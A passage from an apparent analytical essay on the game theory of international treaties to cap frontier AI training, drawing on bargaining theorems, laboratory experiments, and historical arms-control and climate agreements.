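Secrecy can undo the benefit of letting satisfied parties leave. In an example from *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals* (Baliga and Serrano, 2001), each party learns only its own share, and there are again several equilibria. Talking to states one at a time can also delay agreement. *Inefficient Markov perfect equilibria in multilateral bargaining* studies one active party that can move back and forth between the others and play them off against each other. Some equilibria involve wasteful delay, and the longest possible delay grows roughly with the square of the number of parties, so doubling the parties could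 quadruple it.

### When two states hide what a deal is worth

The parties in those models know what an agreement is worth to everyone. Governments usually don't. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this can prevent a deal between two parties under any negotiating procedure, however clever. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, give a proof and set out its conditions:

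- Each party knows what the deal is worth to itself but not to the other, and the two values are independent.
- Neither party can be sure that a mutually beneficial deal exists.
- Both are free to refuse, both are neutral towards risk, and nobody outside subsidises them.

Under these conditions, no procedure can produce every deal that would benefit both sides. Each party gains by misstating how much a deal is worth to it, and rules that remove this incentive cost more than the value the deal creates.

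In one version, A would pay B to accept a cap. The cap's value to A and its cost to B each lie between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each side writes down a price, and they sign at the midpoint if A's offer is at least as high as B's demand. In the best equilibrium, A offers two thirds of its true value plus 1/12, and B demands two thirds of its true cost plus 1/4.

| A's true value | B's true cost | A's offer | B's demand | Result |
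|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.52 | deal |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.52 | no deal |

In the second row, a deal would have created a gain of 0.2, but the two sides miss it because each holds out for a better price than the worst it would accept. They sign only when the gain is at least 0.25, so they miss 44% of the worthwhile deals. Because the missed deals are the small ones, the two sides still get 84% of the total possible gain, and no other procedure gets more on average.

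Even this result requires governments to walk away when their offers have just shown that a deal would benefit both sides. They would probably want to try again. But if both expect a second attempt, each has more reason to make a less generous first offer, and the 84% is no longer assured.

The theorem has exceptions. If both governments were certain that the lowest possible benefit to A exceeded the highest possible cost to B, both would always accept a fixed price between those two amounts. Correlated values can also make agreement easier, and governments that read the same research on AI accidents should have somewhat correlated views of the danger.

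Secrecy does more damage when one state knows something that determines what the deal is worth to the other. Suppose B knows the value of its own training programme, but A knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Closing the programme is always worth one and a half times as much to A as keeping it is worth to B, so closure is always worthwhile. But if A offers 0.6, B accepts only if its programme is worth less than 0.6. Such programmes are worth 0.3 on average, so A pays 0.6 for a closure worth 0.45. A would expect to lose at any other price too, so it makes no offer. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the example of used cars. Ausubel and his co-authors show that no negotiating procedure can make the trade possible unless closure is worth at least twice as much to A as the programme is to B.

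A government that seems eager to sign could have the same effect. A rival may conclude that the government's programme has stalled and that making concessions to limit it would achieve very little.

### Hidden values in a large group

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision that everyone in a group must approve. Each member privately knows how much it would gain or lose, and these values are independent across members. Under mild technical conditions, the chance that the group approves a worthwhile proposal falls towards zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everybody knows that approval is efficient.

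For example, suppose a treaty needs a fund that costs 1.5 per member. Each state gains either 1 or 3 from the treaty, with equal probability, and only that state knows which. A state that claims to gain 1 pays 1, since it would refuse to pay more. The states that admit to gaining 3 split the rest of the cost, and the treaty fails if that comes to more than 3 each.

With two states, a state does better by reporting its gain honestly. If it would gain 3 from a treaty and says so, the treaty is certain, because its payment can cover any shortfall, and its average gain is 1.25. If it claims it would gain only 1, the treaty goes ahead only when the other state reports a gain of 3, and its average gain falls to 1.

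With ten states, a state expects about 1.02 if it reports its gain honestly and about 1.82 if it understates it, as long as the others are honest. The treaty now has a 91% chance of going ahead without this state's extra money, so the state risks little by understating its gain. But the others can reason the same way, and if every state claims to gain 1, the fund raises 10 instead of the 15 it needs and there is no treaty.

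Mailath and Postlewaite's result covers every rule for dividing the cost, so a different rule would not avoid the problem. The proof in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* suggests why. One way to make honesty always the best choice is to give each party the whole gain from the deal. With n parties, this pays out the gain n times, but the deal creates it only once, leaving a shortfall of n − 1 times the gain. Fees for joining can cover some of the shortfall, but a fee can't be higher than the least enthusiastic party would pay.

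*The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) extends the result to members whose values are correlated with their neighbours' values but nearly independent of those of more distant members. Members who gain from an agreement understate their gains, and those who lose exaggerate their losses. Only the chance that a lie will prevent agreement restrains them, and in a large group one member's lie hardly changes that chance.

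Lehrer and Neeman give the American oil industry as an example. One oil field often lies under the land of several owners, and each has a reason to pump before the others do. Nearly everyone agreed that it was more efficient to run each field as a single unit. Yet in 1975, more than a century after the first American discovery, as many as 60% of fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not completely unified, according to research they cite.

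The theorem describes what happens as the number of states grows without limit, so it doesn't mean that a treaty among ten states is hopeless. A state that hosts a fifth of the world's AI chips remains decisive in a group of any size. Lehrer and Neeman also assume anonymous rules, which treat all members alike, while diplomats know whom they are dealing with and have intelligence services to study them.

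Relaxing the other conditions also helps. Dearden (1997), in *Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations*, lists four conditions: values are private and independent, contributions are voluntary, the budget balances, and the group can't exclude anyone from the benefits. If the group can exclude those who claim to gain little, they have a reason to admit how much they gain. For a benefit with a fixed cost, one procedure that uses exclusion becomes almost fully efficient in large groups. A treaty could reserve shared safety tools or chip supplies for its members, but it couldn't exclude anyone from the lower risk of a global disaster.

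A majority vote with compulsory payments would also relax the conditions, by removing the right to refuse. States rarely let a majority decide whether they join a treaty, but they sometimes accept majority decisions once they are members. For example, the parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer can tighten existing controls for all members by a qualified majority. A training treaty could use a similar rule to revise its cap.

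### Unanimity in the laboratory

Experiments show how much of this happens when real people bargain. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2013) put 48 Oxford students in groups of three and had each group divide £20. Each student proposed a division, all three voted on every proposal, and the computer picked one proposal to count. If it failed, the money shrank by 10% and they tried again. Half the students played under majority rule and half under unanimity, and each played 15 times with changing partners.

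In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Part of the gap comes from unanimity requiring one more vote, but the students were also a little more willing to reject offers under that rule. Standard theory predicts that players will accept about 30% of the money. The students rejected offers at that level 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. Above 31%, they accepted about 90% of offers under both rules.

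The likely reason is that refusing an offer is riskier under majority rule, where the next proposer may leave out a player who refuses. In the last ten games, more than three quarters of majority proposals gave one player nothing, while almost every proposal under unanimity gave everyone at least 30%. The veto therefore protected the players but also caused more delay.

The students who held out gained very little. In the 22 cases that Miller and Vanberg could follow under unanimity, students rejected offers averaging 28% of the money and were then offered an average of 32%. But the sum had shrunk by a tenth by then, so the new offers were worth an average of 28.8% of the original.

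A second experiment, reported in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014), tested group size with 101 subjects. Groups of three divided £20, and groups of seven divided £50. This time the money halved after each failure to agree.

| First-round result | Groups of three | Groups of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that passed under majority rule | 88% | 75% |
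| Proposals that passed under unanimity | 74% | 67% |
| Individual yes votes under unanimity | 84% | 91% |

Larger groups failed more often under both rules. But groups of seven still passed 67% of their proposals under unanimity. If the six people who had to approve each proposal had voted independently, and said yes as often as people in groups of three (84% of the time), only 35% would have passed (0.84 to the power of six). The difference is partly because individuals in groups of seven voted yes more often, 91% of the time. Even at that rate, independent votes would have passed only 57% of proposals, so votes on the same proposal evidently tended to be alike.

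Miller and Vanberg found no sign that people became tougher in large groups, though they had expected it. The gap between the two rules was 14 points in groups of three and 8 in groups of seven, though they had expected unanimity to do more harm in large groups. Both findings are encouraging for a multilateral treaty. Larger groups failed more often mainly because more people had to agree and because proposers asked for more relative to an equal share.

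The students were dividing a known sum, so they had none of the private information that the theorems depend on, and an equal split was an obvious compromise. A training limit has no such obvious compromise, because the states start from different positions and disagree about what the cap is worth. The students also couldn't talk to each other. In a later experiment, *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, participants could, but each second of talk raised the chance that the game would end before anyone made a proposal. Groups that needed unanimous agreement talked for longer, and that kind of delay would be dangerous during an arms race.

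Bond and Eraslan (2007) point out in *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* that much of the case against unanimity treats the proposal as fixed. When the proposer has to adapt the offer to the voting rule, voters are often better off under unanimity. Majority rule can also produce agreement too early, according to earlier research cited in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, because a majority may take its share of a surplus that would have grown if everyone had waited. A cap that two states impose on a reluctant third might be premature in this way if better verification tools were a year away.

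### Reading Japan's instructions in 1921

At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, one government got around the problem of private information. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy were negotiating limits on battleships. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that Japan be allowed 6 tons for every 10 of America's. Japan's delegates insisted on 7, which their naval planners considered the minimum for defending the western Pacific.

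American codebreakers under Herbert Yardley were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams. In late November they decoded instructions from Tokyo to avoid a clash with the United States, fall back to 6.5 if necessary, and then to 6 in return for a promise not to strengthen fortifications in the Pacific. Hughes held out for 6, and Japan accepted it in December with the promise on fortifications.

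The final treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000. A 10:7 ratio would have given Japan 367,500. The difference of 52,500 tons equaled one and a half of the largest battleships the treaty permitted. This fits the theory quite well, since a negotiator who knows the other side's reservation value can offer little more than that. But the codebreaking may not have decided the result. Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, already thought his country couldn't afford an arms race with the United States, and Hughes might have stood firm without it.

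The intelligence probably made agreement easier by removing the risk that Hughes would push too far. It may also have produced terms that were harder to sustain. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio from the start, and Yardley caused an outcry in Japan when he published the story in 1931. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, though its war in China and the change of power in Tokyo mattered more to that decision.

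With five parties, the conference also had to deal with a holdout. France reluctantly accepted 175,000 tons of battleships, half of what it had asked for, but refused a low limit on submarines. Britain then refused to limit the smaller ships that hunt submarines. The five powers reached agreement by leaving the numbers of submarines, destroyers and cruisers unlimited, and naval competition moved to cruisers. A training treaty could have a similar gap if one state's refusal led the others to exempt military systems. The naval treaty also couldn't take effect until all five powers had ratified it, which they did by August 1923, a year and a half after signing.

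Each side in an AI negotiation will presumably try to learn the other's instructions too. If only one succeeds, it can expect better terms. If both do, they could settle faster, provided neither breaks off the talks over the spying.

### Approval at home

Japan's delegates answered to a government and a navy that disagreed about the ratio. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam called this kind of situation a two-level game, in which governments bargain with each other at one level and with legislatures, parties and interest groups at the other. He called the agreements that would win approval at home a state's win-set. A treaty has to lie in the win-set of every state that must ratify it.

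A domestic body with a veto therefore affects the zone of agreement in the same way as another state. In the earlier example, any cap from 4 to 7 suited all three states. If A's legislature accepts only 6 or more, the range shrinks to 6 to 7. If it insists on 8 or more, the three governments can't conclude a treaty they all want.

The restriction can still help A's negotiators, because they can truthfully say that a cap of 5 would never pass. This gives governments a reason to stir up domestic opposition to concessions. But Miettinen and Vanberg note Putnam's warning that such tactics can permanently change public attitudes and make the compromise harder to ratify later. For example, if a president spends a year telling voters that any cap is surrender, they may oppose the cap the president eventually negotiates.

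The United States makes treaties unusually hard to approve. Two thirds of the senators voting must support a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. Presidents can avoid this vote by making a political commitment instead, as Barack Obama did with the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, but Donald Trump abandoned that deal in 2018. China would have to consider that the next president might do the same with an AI agreement. China's own legislature ratifies important treaties but follows the Communist Party's leadership, so Chinese negotiators would find it harder to refuse terms by pointing to a domestic veto.

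AI companies have no vote on ratification, but they can affect it. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that put safety duties on developers of very expensive models trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. His stated reasons included that a model's size is a poor guide to its risk, so the veto doesn't prove that the companies caused it. The companies also don't always agree with each other. Anthropic had said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

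The companies also know more than governments do about how much a cap would cost. A company that dislikes the cap has a reason to tell its own government that the cost is higher than it is, and that government may then overstate it again to other governments. An AI negotiation therefore has at least two layers of private information, while the theorems deal with only one.

### The 44 signatures of the test ban treaty

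The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is probably the clearest example of the danger of giving too many states a veto. It bans all nuclear explosions and opened for signature in September 1996, but it can enter into force only after 44 named states ratify it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Several nuclear powers didn't want to be bound while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test.

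India objected to being on the list and blocked the text at the disarmament conference in Geneva. The text's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3, but India could still block its entry into force.

In 2025, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still lacked nine of the 44 ratifications it needed to enter into force. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in November 2023. The treaty was therefore still not in force after 29 years, although 178 states had ratified it.

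About 80% of the named states had ratified, the same proportion as in the arithmetic at the start. If each state decided independently and had a 98% chance of ratifying, the treaty would have only a 41% chance of entering into force. But the missing states are partly waiting for each other. Pakistan has long tied its position to India's, and Russia said it was putting itself on the same footing as the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. US ratification could therefore lead several other states to join, but one state's refusal also gives the others a reason to stay out.

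Although the treaty isn't in force, its organisation has built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, and only North Korea announced any nuclear tests between 1999 and 2025. But the treaty's on-site inspections can't begin until it enters into force.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a much lower threshold. It needed ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any 40 other states, and it entered into force in 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature. France and China stayed out until 1992. If the test ban had needed any 36 of the 44 states, it would have entered into force when Indonesia ratified it in 2012, but it still wouldn't have bound the United States, China or India.

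For a training limit, any such list would have to include the two leading states. It should include another state only if the others would rather have no treaty than one without that state. A and B would gain 3 from a cap on themselves alone, so listing C would let C block an agreement they already want.

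## Free riding and the size of a stable coalition

If A and B leave C off the list of required signatories, C loses its veto, but it can free ride by staying out of the agreement and still benefiting from the safety that A and B provide by limiting their own training. Unlike a holdout, a free rider does best if the others sign without it.

*Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus, 2008) distinguishes between free riding by not joining a treaty and free riding by joining and then breaking its rules. Inspections help only against the second kind, because a state that never joined hasn't accepted the rules.

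### Internal and external stability

Most of the theory comes from research on environmental treaties, which borrowed its test of stability from work on price-fixing cartels. A coalition is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving it, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. Both conditions assume that when one member leaves, the others stay together and adjust their efforts to their own advantage.

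Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, found that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied agreements that members prefer to keep even though no higher authority compels them. He concluded that when many countries share a resource, such agreements can achieve little more than the countries would without cooperating.

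A treaty can benefit every member and still collapse. Each member may prefer the treaty to a race, but the treaty is stable only if each also prefers staying to leaving while the others keep to the limits.

### Why at most three identical states sign

Suppose n identical states each choose how far to restrain their training. Each unit of restraint by any state makes all of them safer and is worth 1 to each. A state that restrains itself by q units loses q²/2 by doing so, which means each further unit brings a larger loss than the last.

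A state acting alone stops at q = 1, where one more unit would cost it more than it gains. The members of a coalition of k states also count the benefits to each other, so each restrains itself by k units. Compared with no treaty, total restraint rises by k(k − 1), and each member's cost rises from 1/2 to k²/2. The gains over no treaty are therefore

member of a coalition of k: k(k − 1) − (k² − 1)/2 = (k − 1)²/2

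outsider facing a coalition of k: k(k − 1).

A member that leaves becomes an outsider facing a coalition of k − 1, so it gets (k − 1)(k − 2). No member gains by leaving if this is at most (k − 1)²/2, which simplifies to

k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0.

The left side equals (k − 1)(k − 3), so the condition holds only when k is between 1 and 3.

| Signatories | Each member's gain if it stays | Its gain if it leaves |
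|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 40.5 | 72 |

In a coalition of three, each member is indifferent between staying and leaving. A fourth state would lose 1.5 by joining, so the coalition does not grow beyond three.

Leaving becomes more tempting as the coalition grows because the saving rises faster than the loss. A member that leaves a group of ten saves 49.5 in costs. It loses 18 in safety, 9 from its own reduced restraint and 9 from the other nine members, who each reduce theirs by one unit. In a group of three, the saving and the loss are both 4.

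If three of ten states sign, the ten together gain 48, or 12% of the 405 they would gain if all signed. The seven outsiders gain 6 each, three times as much as each signatory.

The maximum size of a stable coalition depends on the assumptions. It falls to two countries if damage from emissions rises faster than emissions do, according to *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (2019). Larger coalitions can be stable if the cost of each additional unit of emissions cuts rises steeply at first and then levels off, but they achieve very little. In one case from the paper, 23 of 100 countries sign, and each makes less than a trillionth of the cuts it would make under full cooperation. The last members join only because existing members multiply their cuts each time a country joins, so the cuts before that must be tiny.

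Models that assume identical states describe frontier AI poorly, but allowing for differences between states doesn't necessarily produce a more effective coalition. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Pavlova and de Zeeuw that large stable coalitions may require members that contribute little to the common good. An AI treaty could similarly attract dozens of states that would not have trained a frontier model anyway.

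### The example when states can stay out

In this model, three identical states would together gain 6 from a treaty, and each could get 2 by staying out, so an equal split is just enough to keep all three in. A, B and C would also gain 6 together from a cap on all three, but A and B have more reason to stay out than the identical states do. Suppose that if one state stays out while the other two keep a cap, the outsider would get 3 if it is A, 2.5 if it is B, and 2 if it is C.

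The three states' payoffs from staying outside the cap add up to 7.5. The cap on all three is worth only 6, which is 1.5 less, so no division can keep everyone in, even with unlimited side payments. If A gets 3 and B gets 2.5, only 0.5 is left for C, which could get 2 outside. The cap is still much better than the race for all three.

This calculation assumes that any two states would keep the cap without the third. That is plausible for A and B, which gain 2 and 1 from a cap on themselves. It is much less plausible that B and C would keep the cap while A, already the leader, trained without one. The terms therefore depend on what the remaining states would do if one left.

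| What happens if one state stays out | A and B together need | C needs | Surplus out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other two always keep the cap | 5.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Only A and B would keep it without the third state | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All three race | 0 | 0 | 6 |

In the middle case, C needs a payment of at least 3 to join, instead of the 1 it needed when its refusal would bring back the race. A and B will pay at most 4.

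The middle case resembles Carraro and Siniscalco's finding that coalitions can use their own gains to pay more countries to join, but only with some form of commitment. In the example, paying C works because A and B can't profitably leave once C has its money. If either could leave and the other two would still keep the cap, the payment would not hold the coalition together.

A modest penalty for leaving can have the same effect. Grabisch and colleagues show that such a penalty, whether in money or reputation, can lead to larger stable coalitions. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 for any state that leaves would cut the three states' combined outside options from 7.5 to 6, which is just enough. With ten identical states, keeping all ten in would take a penalty of 31.5 per state, over three quarters of what each gains from the treaty. Other states could also impose trade penalties on those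 that stay out, though Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong ones may lack credibility.

### The threat to end the agreement

The economists Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens reached a much more optimistic conclusion by changing the assumption about what happens after an exit. They used the gamma-core, which is the set of divisions of the gains under which no group of states could do better by leaving together if every state outside the group then acted alone.

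Under this assumption, a state that left the full coalition of ten identical states would get 0 instead of 72, because the other nine would stop cooperating. All ten therefore prefer to stay and get 40.5 each. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, called the two views the "small stable coalitions" thesis and the "grand stable coalition" thesis.

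In the three-state example, any state that left alone would get 0. But A and B could leave together and keep a cap on themselves, so they must get at least 3 between them. If neither leader could gain by leaving with C, the gamma-core would contain every division that gives C between 0 and 3 and splits the rest between A and B, with neither below 0. An equal split of 2 each qualifies.

The remaining members may not carry out the threat to return to full non-cooperation. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* points out that doing so would not be in every remaining member's interest. Finus adds that a theory in which everyone cooperates can't explain why global environmental cooperation has been so difficult.

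In a third approach, which Grabisch and colleagues credit to Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, a state considers whether its exit would lead others to leave too, rather than assuming that the coalition would stay intact or collapse. In the ten-state example, coalitions of three, five and eight are then stable. If a member left the group of eight, two more would follow, because seven and six are not stable sizes. The first to leave would then be outside a coalition of five with a gain of 20, less than the 24.5 it had as a member. A group of eight produces 76% of the possible gain, compared with 12% for a group of three.

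The full group of ten is still unstable under this approach. A member could leave, expecting one more to follow, and get 56 outside the remaining coalition of eight instead of the 40.5 it would get by staying. States that think ahead can therefore sustain a large coalition, but not one that includes all ten.

The threat of collapse can work even if collapse isn't certain. In the example, suppose that an exit brings back the race with probability p, and otherwise the other two states keep the cap. The outside options then add up to 7.5 × (1 − p), which is at most 6 if p is at least 0.2. If the states care only about average payoffs, a one-in-five chance of collapse would be enough to make an agreement possible.

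### Minimum participation clauses

Treaties often contain a version of this threat in a minimum participation clause, which specifies the ratifications needed for the treaty to enter into force. The test ban treaty, for example, requires ratification by 44 listed states. If a clause requires A, B and C to ratify, none of them can free ride by refusing, because a refusal by any one would leave all three without a treaty.

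When the states are identical, the ratification threshold largely determines the size of the coalition. If seven of ten states must ratify for the treaty to take effect, a coalition of seven is stable because every signature is essential. An eighth state would lose by joining, since the treaty is already in force without it. But the coalition may not reach seven, because a state that expects only three others to ratify gains nothing by becoming the fourth.

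The clause works only if each state expects the others to abide by it after one refuses to ratify. Suppose C refuses to ratify a treaty that requires all three. A would lose 2 and B would lose 1 if they went back to the race, so they would be tempted to sign a new treaty without C. C can foresee this and refuse, expecting to get its 2 as an outsider.

A and B could pay C less if replacing the treaty took time. Suppose the benefits are spread evenly over five years, and A and B would race for two years before they could conclude a new treaty. C would then get only three fifths of its free ride, or 1.2, so A and B would have to pay it 2.2 instead of 3. The delay would hurt A and B too, but only if C refused.

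The threat against B is more credible. If B refuses, A is unlikely to limit its own training when only C would do the same, so A would probably race even without the clause. The clause is therefore least credible against states whose participation the others don't need, and these states are the most likely to free ride.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, shows how a threshold can shift bargaining power. To enter into force, it needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries that had produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36%, rejected it in 2001. The threshold didn't prevent this, but it gave Russia bargaining power, because the countries still pursuing the treaty could no longer reach 55% without it. In May 2004, the European Union backed Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised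 on the same day to speed up ratification. The protocol entered into force in February 2005.

Later climate diplomacy also gives reason to doubt a threat to end an agreement if a member leaves. When Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol and the United States left the Paris Agreement, the remaining members kept each treaty going. A state that expects the same reaction to its exit from a training limit would have little reason to fear such a threat. But the comparison holds only if AI restraint works like emissions cuts.

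### Whether AI restraint resembles emissions cuts

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so European cuts reduce warming even if Canada stops cutting. Restraint in AI may not add up in this way. If the main danger comes from the most advanced system anyone trains, then one state's restraint gives no protection while another trains something more dangerous. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because safety depends on whichever state does least.

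Only weak states can free ride on safety. If C couldn't get near the training cap while the treaty was in force, its absence would do A and B almost no harm. A capable state such as B can't free ride in the same way, because racing would create the danger the others were trying to avoid, though it might still race in the hope of winning.

*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* makes a similar point about large emitters. If the world can't avoid a catastrophe without China and the United States, each has an interest in acting as long as it is confident that enough others will. States whose participation is essential then face a problem closer to a trust game than to a prisoner's dilemma.

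This suggests a simple test for who has to sign: could the state pass the cap before the treaty expires? Suppose a state's lag behind the cap is L years of progress at A's full speed. Let s be the state's own speed and g the speed at which the cap rises, both as fractions of A's full speed. The state reaches the cap after

L / (s − g) years,

or never, if s is no greater than g. If the cap starts at A's current level and every outsider advances at full speed, the times are as follows.

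| State | Lag | Fixed cap | Cap rising at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 year | 1 year | 2 years |
| C | 3 years | 3 years | 6 years |
| A distant fourth state | 8 years | 8 years | 16 years |

A five-year treaty with a fixed cap needs A, B and C. If the cap rises at half speed, A and B can sustain the treaty for all five years without C. A stricter treaty may therefore need more signatories than a looser one, because outsiders can reach its cap sooner.

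C's speed could change once the treaty is in force. If companies from A and B moved their training to C, its speed might rise to 1.25, and it would reach the half-speed cap after four years instead of six. If C mostly copies the leaders, it might slow down once they have less to copy. Controls on chip exports to C could also slow it enough that its signature wouldn't matter.

Naval limits between the world wars show how a capable outsider can lead other states to loosen their own limits. Under the Washington treaty, Japan's notice of withdrawal in 1934 ended the limits for all five powers at the end of 1936. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that kept the limit of 35,000 tons per battleship but let them exceed it if an outsider did. After Japan refused to reveal its building plans, they raised the limit to 45,000 tons in 1938, about 18 months after Japan became free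 to build.

The weakest-link view probably overstates the difference between AI and climate. Some dangers depend on how many states train powerful systems, not only on who has the most powerful one. If each of three racing states has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident each year, the combined chance is 5.9%, and it falls to 2% if A and B stop. A and B would gain something from stopping even if C were highly capable and continued, and C could free ride on their restraint as a polluter does. A government's view of who must sign therefore depends on which danger it has in mind.

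### Whether full agreement comes eventually

The stability conditions test one coalition at a time. They don't show whether states that keep negotiating, signing and leaving would eventually reach an agreement that includes everyone. Heitzig's *Does the grand coalition form?* (August 2026) studies this process. In its model, any group can sign an agreement, existing coalitions can join under a wider agreement, and the parties can end agreements. Each player judges a move by its expected payoffs over the whole future.

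Every state covered by an agreement must consent to it. Heitzig considers two rules for ending an agreement. Under the first, any single member can end it, and under the second, every member of the widest agreement affected must consent. Ending an agreement also ends any wider agreement built on it. Whenever states sign an agreement, they divide the added gain so that each gets a positive share.

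Under either rule, an agreement among all the players lasts once they reach it, however patient they are. Three players always reach it, although this result requires a technical condition on ties when one member can end an agreement alone. They reach it because a two-player agreement can return to no agreement only if its own members dissolve it. The same players can't gain both by forming the pair and by dissolving it, so they won't repeatedly do both.

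For four or more players, Heitzig needs added conditions to prove that they will reach full agreement. One is that the players care little about the future and every agreement benefits its signatories. Another is that each player prefers every full agreement to every smaller arrangement. Without such conditions, it is an open question whether they would reach full agreement. States could in principle keep forming and dissolving smaller coalitions forever, although Heitzig shows that they couldn't do so on a fixed schedule.

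As in Fearon's model, patience makes agreement harder to reach. Faster negotiation has the same effect here, because states then lose less from each round of delay.

The result for three players is consistent with the example, where the outside options add up to more than the treaty is worth, because Heitzig leaves out the case in which one state withdraws and the rest stay coordinated. If A and B had first signed their own agreement, C could end the three-state agreement and leave theirs in place, but A couldn't leave and expect B and C to keep a cap together. This is the middle case in the earlier table, where a surplus of 1 remains. Heitzig's theorem therefore has little bearing on treaties that allow a member to withdraw and stay in force for the others, as most treaties do.

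The model also assumes that side payments are unlimited. Without them, an agreement that raises the total might still leave some states worse off, and Heitzig says much of the case for reaching full agreement then fails. This assumption is hard to accept for AI, since compensation might have to take the form of chips, trade concessions or security guarantees. Heitzig also assumes that full cooperation always produces the largest total. A government that sees great benefits in faster AI progress would dispute that.

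In one of Heitzig's examples, an outsider makes a smaller agreement unprofitable for its members. Three players contribute to a public good, and each has less reason to contribute when the others contribute more. When two sign an agreement, the third cuts its contribution from 1/4 to 1/6, so the pair's joint payoff falls from 0.875 to 0.861, although the total payoff for all three rises. A two-state cap could leave its members worse off in the same way if a third state responded to the added safety by taking more risks.

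### A danger point in the laboratory

The model with identical states assumes that every unit of restraint helps equally. If crossing a known threshold would instead bring catastrophe for everyone, free riding becomes much less attractive, because one state's refusal to cooperate could cause the catastrophe. Barrett argued in 2013 that a climate treaty could achieve full cooperation under these conditions, because fear of catastrophe would be enough to make states comply.

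Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this idea in the laboratory. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they found that the fear of crossing a dangerous threshold made cooperation almost certain. Uncertainty about the severity of the catastrophe made no difference, but cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the threshold was.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then measured how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes to undermine cooperation. They divided 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten more that cost €1 each. Each chip contributed paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, every member lost €15. Before contributing,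 the students announced non-binding pledges.

With a threshold of exactly 150, the group could succeed if each student bought ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. Each would then finish with €32.50, compared with €20 if everyone bought only the cheap chips. A student who expected the others to do this had good reason to do the same, because buying fewer chips would save a few euros but lose €15.

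When the threshold could lie anywhere in a range, the total had to reach the top of the range to be safe. Holding back one expensive chip saved a net €0.95, and it raised the chance of losing €15 by 1 divided by the width of the range. Holding back therefore pays if

0.95 > 15 / width, or width > 15.8.

| Threshold | Width of the range | Groups that made sure of avoiding catastrophe | Students who contributed at least what they pledged |
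|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results fit the predicted dividing line well. In the range from 145 to 155, the six groups that fell short still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the catastrophe. In the widest range, only one group reduced its risk, by 7%. The students still cared about the threshold, and many still bought the cheap chips, but pledges had become a way of encouraging others to contribute.

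Better information can help if it arrives in time. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play in groups of six over ten rounds. Most groups began knowing only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. At the start of the sixth round, some learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower range improved cooperation, and not reliably.

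Governments know far less about any danger point in AI than these players knew about theirs. Researchers can't say how much computation would produce a system that escapes control, or whether computation is the right measure. On this evidence, a general warning that training will become dangerous at some point is unlikely to hold a coalition together.

But the dividing line also depends on the size of the loss. In the widest range, refusing to cooperate would stop being worthwhile if the catastrophe cost each student at least €95 instead of €15. A government that expected losing control of AI to do many times more harm than restraint could have reason to cooperate despite great uncertainty. The experiment couldn't test losses on that scale, and governments that disagree about the harm would disagree about which side of the dividing line they were on.

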